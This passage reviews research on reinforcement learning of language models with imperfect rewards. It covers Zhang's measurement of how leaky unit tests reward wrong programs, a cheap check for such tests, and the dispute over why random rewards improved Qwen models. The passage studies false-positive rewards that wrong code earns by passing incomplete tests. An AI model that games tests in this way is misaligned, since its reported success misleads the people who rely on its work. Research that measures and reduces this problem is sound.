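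For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, Zhang ran five seeds for 400 steps with each grader. Zhang then used the stricter tests to score all the policies on 292 problems that none had trained on. Before training, Zhang had decided to call the leaky tests acceptable if using them lowered this score by less than 1.5 points.

As mentioned earlier, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points in this experiment. On the new problems, the policies trained on the stricter tests were 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The upper bound was well inside the 1.5-point margin. The evaluation also used the stricter kind of tests, which should, if anything, have favoured the policies trained on them.

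The result is less reassuring because the policies learned so little. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and about 1.6 on the others, or roughly 2 points overall. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain. The original margin of 1.5 points would have allowed a loss of most of the gain from the leaky tests.

Zhang found several reasons the false positives did so little harm. When a group of rollouts contains both right programs and wrong ones that pass, the update treats them alike. The update pushes harder towards wrong programs when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program. The untrained models already produced most of the recurring wrong outputs. In the largest cluster of these errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different,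 so the policy had not settled on a single trick.

Longer training didn't change this. False positives did not become more common in Zhang's 800-step runs, which used two other models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, with three seeds per grader and a learning-rate schedule that covered the whole run. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against an increase, but the Llama experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. These runs used the same 250 problems, so they don't show what would happen on longer tasks or with larger models.

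The study also includes a check that finds leaky tests before training and takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. This share correlated at 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On problems the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false positives.

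Zhang estimated that only 48% of those false positives were wrong programs. The first estimate was about 69%, but it fell as the rules for separating faulty programs from faulty tests improved.

### When random rewards work too

Others had improved a model with random rewards before Clay and colleagues did. *Spurious Rewards*, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while training on correct rewards raised it by 29.1. If the benefit of correct rewards simply adds to the benefit of training on random ones, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the rewards being correct.

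The gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, and Gupta and Joshi describe three explanations.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which restricts increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, since no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which often led to right answers.

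Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining (contamination). Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. These results are strong evidence that the model had seen many of the problems, but they don't explain how random rewards would bring out the memorised answers.

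Chen and colleagues argued that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. They also found improvements in models from other families, which they attributed to the strength of the starting model. The experiments differed in their prompts, clipping and models, so more than one explanation may be right.

Even while this dispute is unsettled, researchers can design a better experiment by including two control runs, one with random rewards and one that rewards only the answer format. The format-only run shows how much of the gain comes from learning the expected layout. Both should start from the same checkpoint as the main comparison. If random rewards also raise the plateau, a similar rise with a better grader is weak evidence of a reward limit.

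The test problems should be newer than the model's training data. Wu and colleagues' completion test is a useful extra check, because a recent benchmark can still contain old problems.

Experiments need several model families because the same training can affect them differently. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems, and the two families' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths. In Zhang's study, on new problems where the original MBPP tests were leaky, the Qwen model scored 1.6 points higher after training on the stricter tests, while the DeepSeek model scored 1.4 points lower. Neither result is firm, but a study of only one of these models could easily have presented its result as the general effect.

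Pass@k helps distinguish lost ability from poor reliability. If pass@k falls during training, the policy may have abandoned methods that some problems require. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after maths training, and found that the average number of distinct solution methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the responses after training used a method that was absent from the 16 earlier responses to the same question.

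Training sometimes widens the range of problems a model can solve. On BoxNet, a planning task, the Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's share also rose, even though its single-attempt accuracy fell. Anyone comparing graders by single-attempt accuracy alone would have counted the Gemma run as a failure.
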